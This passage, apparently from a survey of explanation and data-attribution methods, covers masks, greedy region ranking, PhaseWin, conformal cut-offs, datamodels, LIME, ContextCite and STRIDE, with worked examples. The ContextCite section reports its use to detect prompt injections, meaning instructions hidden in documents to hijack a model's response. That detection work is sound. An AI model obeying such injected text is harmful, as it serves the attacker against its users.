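At λ = 0.1, the best masks keep two regions of photo 1 and three of photo 2. At λ = 0.25, they keep two regions of photo 1 and none of photo 2. For photo 2, a mask with one or two regions is not the best at any λ, because the third region adds more than the other two together. A user who saw only the masks might conclude that the model relied on more of photo 2 than of photo 1, or on nothing in photo 2, depending on λ, which has nothing to do with the model.

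One remedy is to fix the number of selected features instead of penalizing it. L2X, the method of *Learning to Explain* (2018), trains a network to select exactly k features from any input so as to maximize the *mutual information* between those features and the model's output, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information is hard to compute, so L2X trains a second network to imitate the original model from the selected features, with the rest set to zero. The better this network imitates the model, the higher the lower bound it gives on the mutual information. During training, L2X makes the selection differentiable with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to random sampling.

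After training, L2X explains a new input with one run of the selector. But the selector picks features that let the imitating network recover the original model's output. The original model might give a different answer if it received only those features. L2X also uses the same budget k for every input, although some decisions depend on more features than others.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) applies a budget to Fong and Vedaldi's image masks. It fixes the share *a* of the image that the mask keeps, then searches a set of smooth masks for the one that gives the highest model output at that area. The result depends only on *a*, without a trade-off between output and mask size. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the masks are also easier to interpret.

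To choose the area, the method repeats the search for several values of a and takes the smallest one at which the output reaches a set level, as in the previous section's threshold rule. With a level of 0.5, photo 1 needs one region and photo 2 needs three, and the difference now reflects how the model responds to each photo. The paper calls the resulting mask *extremal* because no smaller mask produces the required output. This holds only if the optimizer found the best mask at every area, and a gradient search on a neural network can get stuck at a worse one.

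### Ranking image regions

Another approach ranks the parts of the image without fixing the explanation's size in advance. LIMA and its successors divide an image into about 50 to 100 regions, often *superpixels* (patches of similar colour), and add them one at a time by adaptive greedy selection. Using regions makes the search practical and avoids scattered pixels without a roughness penalty, but the explanation can't be finer than the regions.

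Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, define the goal as finding the order of regions that gives the highest total when the scores of the first region, the first two, the first three and so on are added up. They give LIMA's score as the sum of two terms. The *consistency* term is the probability of the predicted class when only the selected regions remain. The *collaboration* term is one minus the probability of that class when the selected regions are removed.

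Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, weight the terms and add a third for confidence, which approaches 1 as the model's raw class scores grow, whichever class scores highest. They stop the search when the consistency term reaches 0.7. For models that generate text, a successor called EAGLE adds up the same two quantities over the generated tokens. Another successor, VPS, applies the search to object detectors.

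These rankings can also be used in training. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier so that the search would pick corresponding regions in an image and its flipped or rotated copy. On a dataset with 100 image classes, their measure of the explanations' stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers usually judge a ranking of image regions by two curves. For the *insertion curve*, they start with the image fully masked, restore the regions in order of rank and plot the model's output after each step. For the *deletion curve*, they start with the full image and remove the regions in the same order. The average height of each curve is its *area under the curve* (AUC). A good ranking has a high insertion AUC, because the output rises early, and a low deletion AUC.

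The three-element example gives these values for two rankings:

| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.27 |
| a, b, c | 0, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 |

The ranking that starts with c does better on both measures. These measures don't require human judgement about which regions should matter, but they depend on the mask value and on how the model responds to images with missing regions.

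Summed over all steps, the consistency terms in LIMA's score add up to the insertion curve and the collaboration terms subtract the deletion curve. When regions have equal area, the best ordering by Chen and colleagues' definition is therefore the one with the largest gap between the two AUCs. The search optimizes the measure researchers then use to judge it, so a high AUC shows that the search worked but is weaker evidence that the explanation is better in other respects.

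*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. On photographs that the image-text model CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, greedy search had an insertion AUC of 0.82, against 0.44 for a simple map of the output's gradient. But the gradient map did slightly better on μ-fidelity, which measures how well the scores of randomly chosen groups of regions predict the drop in output when those groups are removed. It scored 0.188, against 0.174 for greedy search. On another version of CLIP, greedy search was slightly ahead.

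### Why the score cannot be submodular

Proponents of these searches have often justified them by the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection on submodular functions. Gu and colleagues prove that this guarantee doesn't apply. Let U be the set of all regions and G(X) the model's output when only the regions in X remain. They write the two-term score as

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X).

F(X) and F(U without X) sum to 2G(U) because their other terms cancel. So if a change to X raises F(X), the opposite change to the remaining regions lowers their score by the same amount. A region e outside X therefore has the same marginal gain when it joins X as when it joins all the other regions outside X.

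When X is empty, the gain of e when it joins nothing equals its gain when it joins everything else. In a submodular function, gains never grow as the set grows, so these are the largest and smallest gains e can have. Since they are equal, e has the same gain whatever set it joins. This applies to every region, so F is additive. A score of this form can therefore be submodular only if the regions don't interact.

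The three-element example shows the failure. Let G be its set function v, so that G(U) = 0.9:

| X | G(X) | G(U without X) | F(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| a, c | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |

Element a adds 0 to the empty set but 0.8 to {c}, so its gain grows. The example also shows why the removal term is useful. A search that used G alone would stop after adding c, because the output is already 0.9. A search that uses F also adds a, because removing a and c together destroys the prediction. The resulting set, {a, c}, is both a sufficient set and a flipping set.

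The output G need not be submodular either. If it were submodular and never fell, each greedy step would add no more than the one before. Gu and colleagues plotted the output during greedy searches on the same image with two models that locate objects, Grounding DINO and Florence-2. The gains mostly shrank with Grounding DINO but tended to grow with Florence-2, which suggests that the regions affect Florence-2's output mainly in combination. Jiao and colleagues also avoid assuming strict submodularity and treat the search as a method that works well in practice.

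### PhaseWin's shortcut

With 50 regions, full greedy search calculates 1,275 scores, and each takes two runs of the model, one on the selected regions and one on the rest. That makes 2,550 runs for one explanation, and 10,100 with 100 regions. Gu and colleagues' algorithm, PhaseWin, keeps the score F but rescores fewer regions. It works in phases:

1. Score every remaining region and select the one with the largest gain, called the anchor.
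2. Compare the other gains with the anchor's. Put regions above a set fraction of it in a pool, discard those below a much smaller fraction, and leave the rest for the next phase.
3. Take the most promising regions from the pool, up to a fixed number called the window size. Rescore some of them, then add them to the ranking or postpone them, and refill the window from the pool.
4. End the phase when a rescored gain falls too far below the latest reference gain, and start again at step 1 with the regions left for later.

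In the three-element example, the first scan gives gains of 0 for a, 0 for b and 1.0 for c. PhaseWin selects c as the anchor and discards a and b, although a would add 0.8 once c is selected. This shortcut is risky when a region becomes important only after another is present. Gu and colleagues set the discarding fraction very low, so PhaseWin rarely discards a region in practice.

Their theoretical guarantees require conditions that exclude such cases. F must never fall, and the regions must form q blocks, such as the parts of an object. The first region selected from a block must bring a large gain, and further regions from the same block must add only a little. The large gains must form a submodular function of the blocks. Each phase then activates at least one new block, so there are at most q + 1 phases. If the window size is fixed and q doesn't depend on the number of regions n, the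 number of runs grows in proportion to n instead of n².

However, these conditions conflict with the symmetry of F. In a block with two regions, d and e, region e has a large gain when it joins the empty set, because it activates the block. When e joins all the other regions, its gain is small, because d has already activated the block. But the proof above showed that these two gains are equal, so the conditions can hold for F only if every block contains a single region. There are then as many blocks as regions, and the bound on the number of runs is quadratic again. The theorem could still apply to a search that used G alone.

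Gu and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, PhaseWin's selection comes close to the 63 per cent guarantee. The regions it discards must not include the last candidate from any block that still matters, and F must rise and fall roughly with G. To show why F has to track G, they use a chain of elements in which G counts the neighbouring pairs with exactly one member selected. Any selection and its complement then have the same G, so F is zero everywhere and cannot be used to rank anything.

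The evidence that PhaseWin's model runs grow linearly with the number of regions is mainly experimental. With Grounding DINO and fixed settings, PhaseWin took an average of 537 runs for 50 regions, 707 for 64 and 1,193 for 100, which is close to proportional to the number of regions. But in their main experiments, Gu and colleagues used a larger window and a stricter exit rule for 100 regions. PhaseWin then took 2,853 runs, 5.3 times as many as for 50 regions, while greedy search took four times as many.

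### How close PhaseWin comes to greedy search

The table compares the two methods on several tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes captions for images, and the target there is the probability of selected words.

| Task and model | Runs, greedy | Runs, PhaseWin | Insertion AUC, greedy | Insertion AUC, PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classification, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1,736 | 872 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| Misclassified images, evidence for the true class, CLIP RN101 | 1,748 | 836 | 0.275 | 0.219 |
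| Object detection, Grounding DINO, 50 regions | 2,549 | 537 | 0.520 | 0.479 |
| Object detection, Grounding DINO, 100 regions | 10,100 | 2,853 | 0.546 | 0.514 |
| Object detection, Florence-2, 50 regions | 2,548 | 2,184 | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,932 | 1,402 | 0.628 | 0.616 |

Across nine classification tests, PhaseWin retained 92.5 per cent of greedy search's insertion AUC with a little over half the runs. It also had a far higher insertion AUC than RISE, which scores each region by the model's average output over many random masks that keep it. On correctly classified images with CLIP ViT-L/14, RISE reached 0.636 with 5,000 runs. PhaseWin saved far fewer runs on Florence-2, where the regions seem to work in combination. It also lost more accuracy when the target was a class the model had not chosen.

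Gu and colleagues report savings of up to 29 times on detection, but that figure compares PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100. In that test, on objects the model had failed to detect, PhaseWin had an insertion AUC of 0.079, compared with 0.116 for greedy search. Dividing the image into fewer regions would also reduce the number of runs greedy search needs. On the detection task in the table, greedy search with 50 regions took fewer runs than PhaseWin with 100 and had a slightly higher insertion AUC. PhaseWin beat greedy search in a few tests, such as when Grounding DINO had picked out the wrong object. Postponing a choice can sometimes avoid an early mistake that greedy search would never revise.

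The gap between greedy search and PhaseWin varies widely between images. Across 27,000 comparisons on classification, greedy search's insertion AUC averaged 4.1 points higher on a scale of 100. The gap exceeded 10 points in 13 per cent of cases, which accounted for more than half of greedy search's total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute the large gaps to dividing the image too finely, which splits the evidence into fragments with unstable scores. They examined the three worst cases and found that using fewer regions closed the gap, but three cases are weak evidence for a general cause. A user who runs only PhaseWin also has no direct way to tell which images are difficult.

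### Calibrating where to stop

A ranking still leaves open how many regions to show. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, set the cut-off with *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past cases to control how often a method fails on new ones. It works with any method that gives each pixel a score. For a confidence level of 95 per cent, the procedure is:

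1. Score the pixels of several hundred or more calibration images.
2. For each image, find the highest cut-off at which the pixels scoring at or above it still give the model's original class when the rest are masked. This is the image's own cut-off.
3. Choose a common cut-off that about 95 per cent of the images' own cut-offs reach or exceed.
4. For a new image, keep every pixel that scores at least the common cut-off.

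Like a penalty weight, the common cut-off can select very different amounts from different images, but it is calibrated to a failure rate. A variant for superpixels keeps a whole superpixel if enough of its pixels score above the cut-off.

Alkhatib and Lowry state that the resulting subset preserves the prediction with a probability of at least 95 per cent, but their proof supports a weaker claim. If the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same source, the chance that the common cut-off is higher than the new image's own is at most 5 per cent, plus a rounding term of about one divided by the number of calibration images. Otherwise, the selected pixels *contain* a sufficient subset, but they may also contain pixels that count against the decision.

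For example, suppose a film review consists of the words "great", "not" and "boring", which an attribution method scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The review's own cut-off is 0.9, because "great" alone preserves the positive decision. A common cut-off of 0.4 is lower, as the guarantee requires, but it selects "great" and "not", which together reverse the decision. The stronger claim would follow if adding elements to a sufficient subset always left it sufficient, but masking doesn't ensure this.

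The experiments show that this matters in practice. Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods on six sets of images. The table gives the results on Imagenette, a set with ten classes of photographs, for FastSHAP, a network that they used to estimate Shapley values:

| Confidence level | Pixels: share of image kept | Pixels: class preserved | Superpixels: share of image kept | Superpixels: class preserved |
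|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 96.4% | 59% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 37% | 84.8% | 37% | 96.0% |
| 90% | 16% | 80.7% | 27% | 92.9% |
| 85% | 11% | 77.7% | 23% | 90.1% |

With single pixels, the class survived at a rate well below the confidence level. Superpixels did better, but still fell short of the 95 per cent level in 12 of 25 combinations of data and attribution method, compared with 19 for single pixels. These counts exclude one set of images whose figures appear to be misprinted. Some of the smaller shortfalls could be due to chance.

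The size of the subset depends on how well the scores rank the pixels. With superpixels and a 95 per cent confidence level, subsets chosen using FastSHAP scores covered an average of 24 per cent of the image in a set of animal photographs, but 95 per cent in a set with 102 kinds of flower. With KernelSHAP, another way to estimate Shapley values, the average was at least 94 per cent in every set. An explanation can therefore meet the confidence level by keeping nearly the whole image.

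The stronger claim would be true if step 2 recorded the highest cut-off for which that cut-off and every lower one preserve the class, rather than the highest cut-off that preserves it. The selected subset would then preserve the class whenever the common cut-off was no higher than the recorded one. In the film review, the recorded cut-off would be 0.2, which keeps all three words. The subsets would be larger, and the guarantee would still be an average over images, so the failures could be concentrated in one class or one kind of photograph.

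## Fitting a sparse model to random subsets

Greedy and gradient searches use earlier results to choose each new subset. One can instead test random subsets and fit a simple formula to the results. This formula, called a *surrogate model*, predicts the target function's value for untested subsets, and its weights serve as the explanation.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the elements.
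2. Find the target function's value v(S) for each subset S, by retraining on S or by masking everything else.
3. Fit a weighted sum to the results. Each element j has an *inclusion indicator* zⱼ, which is 1 if S contains the element and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … , with one weight per element.
4. Report the elements whose weights are not zero.

Step 3 chooses the weights that minimize

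average of (w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … − v(S))² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Statisticians call this fit the *lasso*. It uses the same L1 penalty as image masks, but here the penalty limits how many elements the formula uses, not how many the model receives. The elements with nonzero weights are those whose presence helps predict the output across many subsets, so they need not form a sufficient subset or a flipping set.

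### How the penalty selects elements

With three elements, we can use all eight subsets instead of a sample. In the example with a, b and c, the value is 0.9 whenever c remains, 0.8 when only a and b remain, and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, an element's weight is the average value of the subsets that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. For a this is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.2, and for c it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The penalty then moves each weight towards zero by 2λ, until it reaches zero:

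| λ | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights reach exactly zero because the penalty rises at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero. If giving an element a small weight reduces the prediction error by less than it adds to the penalty, the weight stays at zero. A penalty on squared weights barely increases near zero, so it would shrink the weights of a and b without making them exactly zero.

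A low λ lets the formula fit noise, and a high λ drops elements that matter. The standard remedy is to try several values and keep the one whose formula best predicts subsets left out of the fit. That value may not give the shortest explanation.

### Datamodels: 300,000 retrained networks

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to training data. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and a set of 21,404 satellite images. The target was the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.

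For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training images. A machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 of them a day, so training them all would take about a week. They could use the same networks for every prediction by running each one on all the test images. For each image, they chose λ by checking the fit against a separate group of networks. Without the penalty, a fit to all 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than a fit to 10,000 networks with the best λ.

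To test the formulas, they drew new halves of the training data, trained 100 networks on each half and averaged the outputs. The correlation between predicted and average outputs, pooled over 10,000 test images, was above 0.99. Part of this correlation comes from differences between images, since some are easy whichever half a network trains on, but the relationship was also close to linear for individual images.

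The formulas also predicted the effect of removing a few images from the full training set, although they had been fitted only to smaller subsets. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in five different ways. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, using subsets with half of the training set, and 0.90 on the satellite images, using subsets with 75 per cent.

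Because the sparse model is a weighted sum, removing the k training examples with the largest weights lowers its predicted output more than removing any other k. Ilyas and colleagues used this to search for small sets whose removal flips a prediction. They retrained without the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, estimated the size at which the prediction would flip, and added 20 per cent for safety. Retraining confirmed the flip for more than 90 per cent of 300 test images. Removing fewer than 40 examples was enough for a fifth of the images, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half, though the paper's introduction puts the figure for half at under 200. The best alternative method, from a group that included influence scores, needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the images.

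The weights depend on how much data each subset keeps, because each weight is an average over the subsets the researcher chose to sample. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on 10, 20 and 75 per cent of the images, and found that the weights from each fraction predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others. The three-element example suggests why. Element a matters only when b is present and c is absent, which happens in a quarter of the subsets if each element stays with probability 0.5. If each stays with probability 0.9, it happens in only 9 per cent, and the weights of a, b and c become about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.25.

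### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), by which Park and colleagues judged TRAK, also relies on models retrained on random subsets. Suppose a method gives four training examples p, q, r and s the scores 3, 2, 1 and −1. We train a model on each of five random pairs and compare its output with the sum of the pair's scores:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
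|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | 5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| q, r | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| p, s | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| q, s | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| r, s | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of subsets and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 4 and m is 5, so the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Researchers usually report the average over many test inputs.

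Doubling all four scores would not change the LDS, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Randomness in training lowers the LDS, and its assumption that the effects of training examples add up is disputed.

### LIME: weighting samples near the input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already used the procedure to explain predictions by parts of the input. Its method, LIME, deletes random words from a text or greys out random superpixels in an image, then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. A weighted sum can't describe a complicated classifier everywhere, so LIME gives more importance to samples close to the original input. A sample at distance D counts in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where the user sets the width σ.

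The user also chooses the number of elements, K. LIME lowers λ until the lasso has selected K elements, then refits their weights without the penalty, which reverses the shrinkage. In the three-element example, if all subsets counted equally and K were 1, the lasso would select c and the refit would restore its weight to 0.7.

To test whether LIME finds the words a classifier uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review. With 15,000 samples per review and K set to 10, LIME found more than 90 per cent of these words, though it was not penalized for including irrelevant ones. A greedy search that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. Random subsets reveal such words because they sometimes also leave out the other words that hide the effect. For the same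 reason, element a gets a weight of 0.2 even though removing it alone has no effect.

In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same predictions with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Seeing the images twice may account for some of the change.

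Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting by distance to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting these explanations. A user can at least run LIME twice and see whether it selects the same words. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest showing users how well the weighted sum fits the samples.

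### ContextCite: the sentences behind a statement

A chatbot may receive several news articles along with a question. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) try to identify which parts of this text, called the context, led the language model to make a particular statement. They call this task *context attribution*. It differs from finding a citation that supports the statement, because a sentence the model misread can lead to the statement without supporting it.

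Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the elements sources, and these are usually sentences. ContextCite deletes each source with probability one half and records the probability p that the model would still generate the same statement. It fits the weighted sum to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, because a weighted sum fitted to p itself could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all samples equally, and it sets λ to 0.01 for every text.

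In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough for a good fit. An ordinary regression would need at least as many samples as weights, but the lasso can work with fewer when most weights are zero. If only k of d sentences matter, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k log d. With 32 samples, an explanation takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can happen in parallel and one set covers every statement in the response.

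Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they deleted the top-scoring sentences. They also computed the LDS, using random deletions instead of retraining. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. The attention-based scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The LDS was lower when the elements were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and words interact more strongly than sentences do.

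The method can also expose *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to take control of the response. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time, though the two test sets for Phi-3-mini had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the injected text. However, the model also refused when the injection was removed.

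Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the weighted sum to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. They advise users to hold back a few samples and check the weighted sum's predictions against them. The method can also miss indirect sources. If a response says that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from its own previous sentence.

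### STRIDE: simulating the retrained models

Training hundreds of thousands of language models is out of the question. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace each retrained model with a small correction to the existing one. The correction, called a *steering operator*, turns the model's internal activations into a shift in its output scores. They learn one for each random subset of the training data, with three aims:

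- The correction should improve the model's predictions on the texts in the subset.
- It should barely change the predictions on other texts.
- The effects of the corrections on the loss should fit a weighted sum over the training examples.

The method explains the prediction for a new text by applying each correction in turn, recording how much the loss falls, and running the lasso on the results.

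They support this with a theorem from *compressive sensing*, the study of recovering a mostly zero list of numbers from few measurements. If effects are exactly additive and only k of n training examples matter, a suitable random design needs on the order of k log(n/k) subsets. For 50 influential texts among 11.4 million, that gives about 617 subsets, which is only a rough guide because the expression omits a constant factor. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000. The third training aim builds additivity into the corrections, so a good fit to them doesn't show that retrained models would behave the same way.

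They computed the LDS for language models of four sizes, with 500 test texts each. AirRep is a method that learns to score training texts from their representations:

| Parameters | STRIDE | AirRep | LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 537 million | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| 897 million | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.114 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.167 | not feasible | 0.114 |

STRIDE did best at every size, but all these correlations are low. Its clearest advantage is speed. On the largest model it took 9.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGra and 116 for AirRep.

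In fine-tuning, STRIDE had the highest LDS on two of four datasets, while AirRep did better on the other two, by 0.46 to 0.40 on one of them. The typical prediction had between about 17,000 and 81,000 nonzero weights, compared with about 55 in pretraining. By the same expression, recovering that many weights would take tens of thousands of subsets. On CIFAR-10, where Dagli and colleagues retrained networks to compute the LDS, LoGra and another gradient method, TracIn, beat STRIDE.

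### What a weighted sum gets wrong

Even with unlimited samples, a weighted sum can't represent elements that interact. This is the best fit to the three-element example, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 and no penalty:

| Elements that remain | Actual value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0.2 |
| b | 0 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| a, b | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| a, c | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b, c | 0.9 | 0.9 |
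| a, b, c | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The fit accounts for 78 per cent of the variance. But with the decision threshold at 0.7, it wrongly implies that a and b together are not enough for the decision, and therefore that removing c alone would flip it. The weights show that a and b both have some effect, but not that the effect of each depends on the other.

Adding terms for pairs would not be enough. The exact formula is 0.9c + 0.8ab − 0.8abc, where each letter stands for the element's inclusion indicator, and it includes a term with all three elements. The number of possible terms doubles with every new element. However, the same function can also be written with just two products:

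v = 0.9 × c + 0.8 × a × b × (1 − c).

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of structure. Its TNDM-CP model adds up R products, each with one factor of the form α + βz for every element. With 24 elements and four products, the model has 192 numbers to fit, compared with 16.8 million possible subsets. A variant, TNDM-TT, links the elements in a chain of small matrices, so its accuracy depends on the order of the elements.

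They tested both on a task in which a small transformer had to combine three steps of arithmetic, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The elements were 24 groups of training examples. Some groups taught the same step and could replace one another, while groups that taught different steps were useful only together. The researchers trained a new transformer on each sampled subset and compared how well different formulas predicted the results for new subsets. They also asked how performance would change if every group that taught one required step were missing. Lower errors are better:

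| Formula | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error when a whole step is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets hardly improved the weighted sum, which suggests that its form limited its accuracy. But Heidari and colleagues designed the task to have strong interactions of the type their models represent well. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on mixtures of facts about sport and music. TNDM-CP explained 67 per cent of the variance in new results, against 58 per cent for the weighted sum. On news classification, TNDM-TT gave the most accurate estimates of Shapley values with 128 samples, but simpler formulas did better across the full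 range of sample sizes.

These experiments used at most a few dozen groups, whereas Ilyas and colleagues gave each of 50,000 images its own weight. A formula with products also has no single weight per element, so a user has to query or search it to find an influential subset. Better predictions did not always help find one. On a version of the arithmetic task with 12 groups, the subset ranked first by each of TNDM-TT, kernel regression and a formula with terms for up to three groups covered every required step.

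## Whether the effects of training examples add up

Adding up influence scores or fitting a weighted sum treats training examples as if they did not interact. Linear regression is a good test of this assumption because an exact formula gives the effect of removing any group of points. Any error in the sums there cannot come from randomness in training or a poor approximation of the Hessian.

### Leverage

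The *leverage* h of a training point is the amount by which the fitted value at that point rises when its own outcome rises by one. If x is the list of the point's input values and N is the sum of xxᵀ over all training points, then

h = xᵀN⁻¹x.

A point's leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. Points with unusual inputs have the highest leverage. The leverages of all the points add up to the number of parameters, so with 1,000 points and 10 parameters the average is 0.01.

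Dividing a point's influence score by 1 − h gives the exact effect of removing it on a prediction, as it did for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Hu and colleagues point out that the influence function leaves out this factor of 1/(1 − h). When the leverage h is 0.9, the true effect is ten times the score. The omission can also change the ranking of points. A point with a score of 1 and a leverage of 0.8 has an effect of 5, which is larger than the effect of about 2.2 for a point with a score of 2 and a leverage of 0.1.

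### Two copies of one point

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to four points: two copies of (2, 10) and two copies of (1, 0). The squares of the x values add up to 10, so each copy of (2, 10) has a leverage of 4/10 = 0.4. The fitted slope is 4.

| Removed | New slope | Actual change | Summed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of (2, 10) | 3.33 | −0.67 | −0.4 |
| Both copies of (2, 10) | 0 | −4 | −0.8 |

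Removing both copies has six times the effect of removing one, and five times what summed influence predicts. A single remaining copy keeps the slope high, but once both are gone, only the points at (1, 0) determine it.

Hu and colleagues give the general rule. If the data contain c copies of a point, each with leverage h, then removing all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This is always more than c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. The actual effect is 1/(1 − ch) times the summed influence. A large enough cluster can therefore mislead the sum even if each member has little leverage, as these figures for h = 0.01 show:

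| Copies removed | Effect compared with removing one | Effect compared with summed influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 99 | 2 |
| 90 | 891 | 10 |

As with the mean, the error reverses when we add points. Adding two more copies of (2, 10) raises the slope by 0.44, not the predicted 0.8.

### Amplification and cancellation

Points need not be identical to interact. The *cross-leverage* of two points is the amount by which the fitted value at one rises when the outcome of the other rises by one. For a group S, let M be the table with the members' leverages on its diagonal and their cross-leverages elsewhere. Let r list the members' residuals (fitted value minus actual outcome), and let s list how much the target prediction rises when each member's outcome rises by one. The effect of removing the group is then exactly

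sᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r.

Replacing M with zero gives the sum of the influence scores. Keeping only its diagonal gives the sum of the exact individual effects, which still differs from the group's actual effect if the cross-leverages matter. Hu and colleagues call it *amplification* when a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects, and *cancellation* when a group has a smaller effect than one of its subsets.

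Five points are enough to produce both. We fit a line with an intercept to A = (−2, 1), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 0), D = (1, 0) and E = (2, −10). The line predicts −1.8 at x = 0. We want to raise this prediction as much as possible by removing two points.

| Removed | Prediction at x = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| B | −1.69 | +0.11 |
| C | −2.25 | −0.45 |
| D | −2.94 | −1.14 |
| E | 0.1 | +1.9 |
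| A and E | 0 | +1.8 |
| B and E | 0.21 | +2.01 |
| A and B | 1.67 | +3.47 |

One-pass selection picks E and A, which have the largest individual effects. Removing both raises the prediction by less than removing E alone. E pulls the right end of the line down and tips the left end up, leaving A below the line. Without E, the line is almost flat and A lies above it, so also removing A lowers the prediction.

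Adaptive selection avoids this mistake because it rescores the other points after removing E, and then chooses B. But it also misses the best pair, A and B, whose joint effect is almost four times the sum of their individual effects. These neighbours hold the left end of the line in place, and if only one is removed, the other still holds it there. Adaptive selection can't find the pair because it starts by removing E and never puts a point back.

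### When greedy selection fails

Hu and colleagues prove that such failures occur in a whole family of regressions. In their construction, every outcome fits a linear rule exactly except those of two points, which miss it by ε and pε. The target is the prediction at a weighted average of these two points. They show that, for some value of p:

- Selection by influence score misses the single most influential point, if the point with error ε has more leverage than the other.
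- Selection by exact individual effects misses the best pair through cancellation, if the two points have any cross-leverage.
- Selection by exact individual effects misses the best set of c points through amplification, if there are c copies of each of the two points and their leverages differ in the same way.

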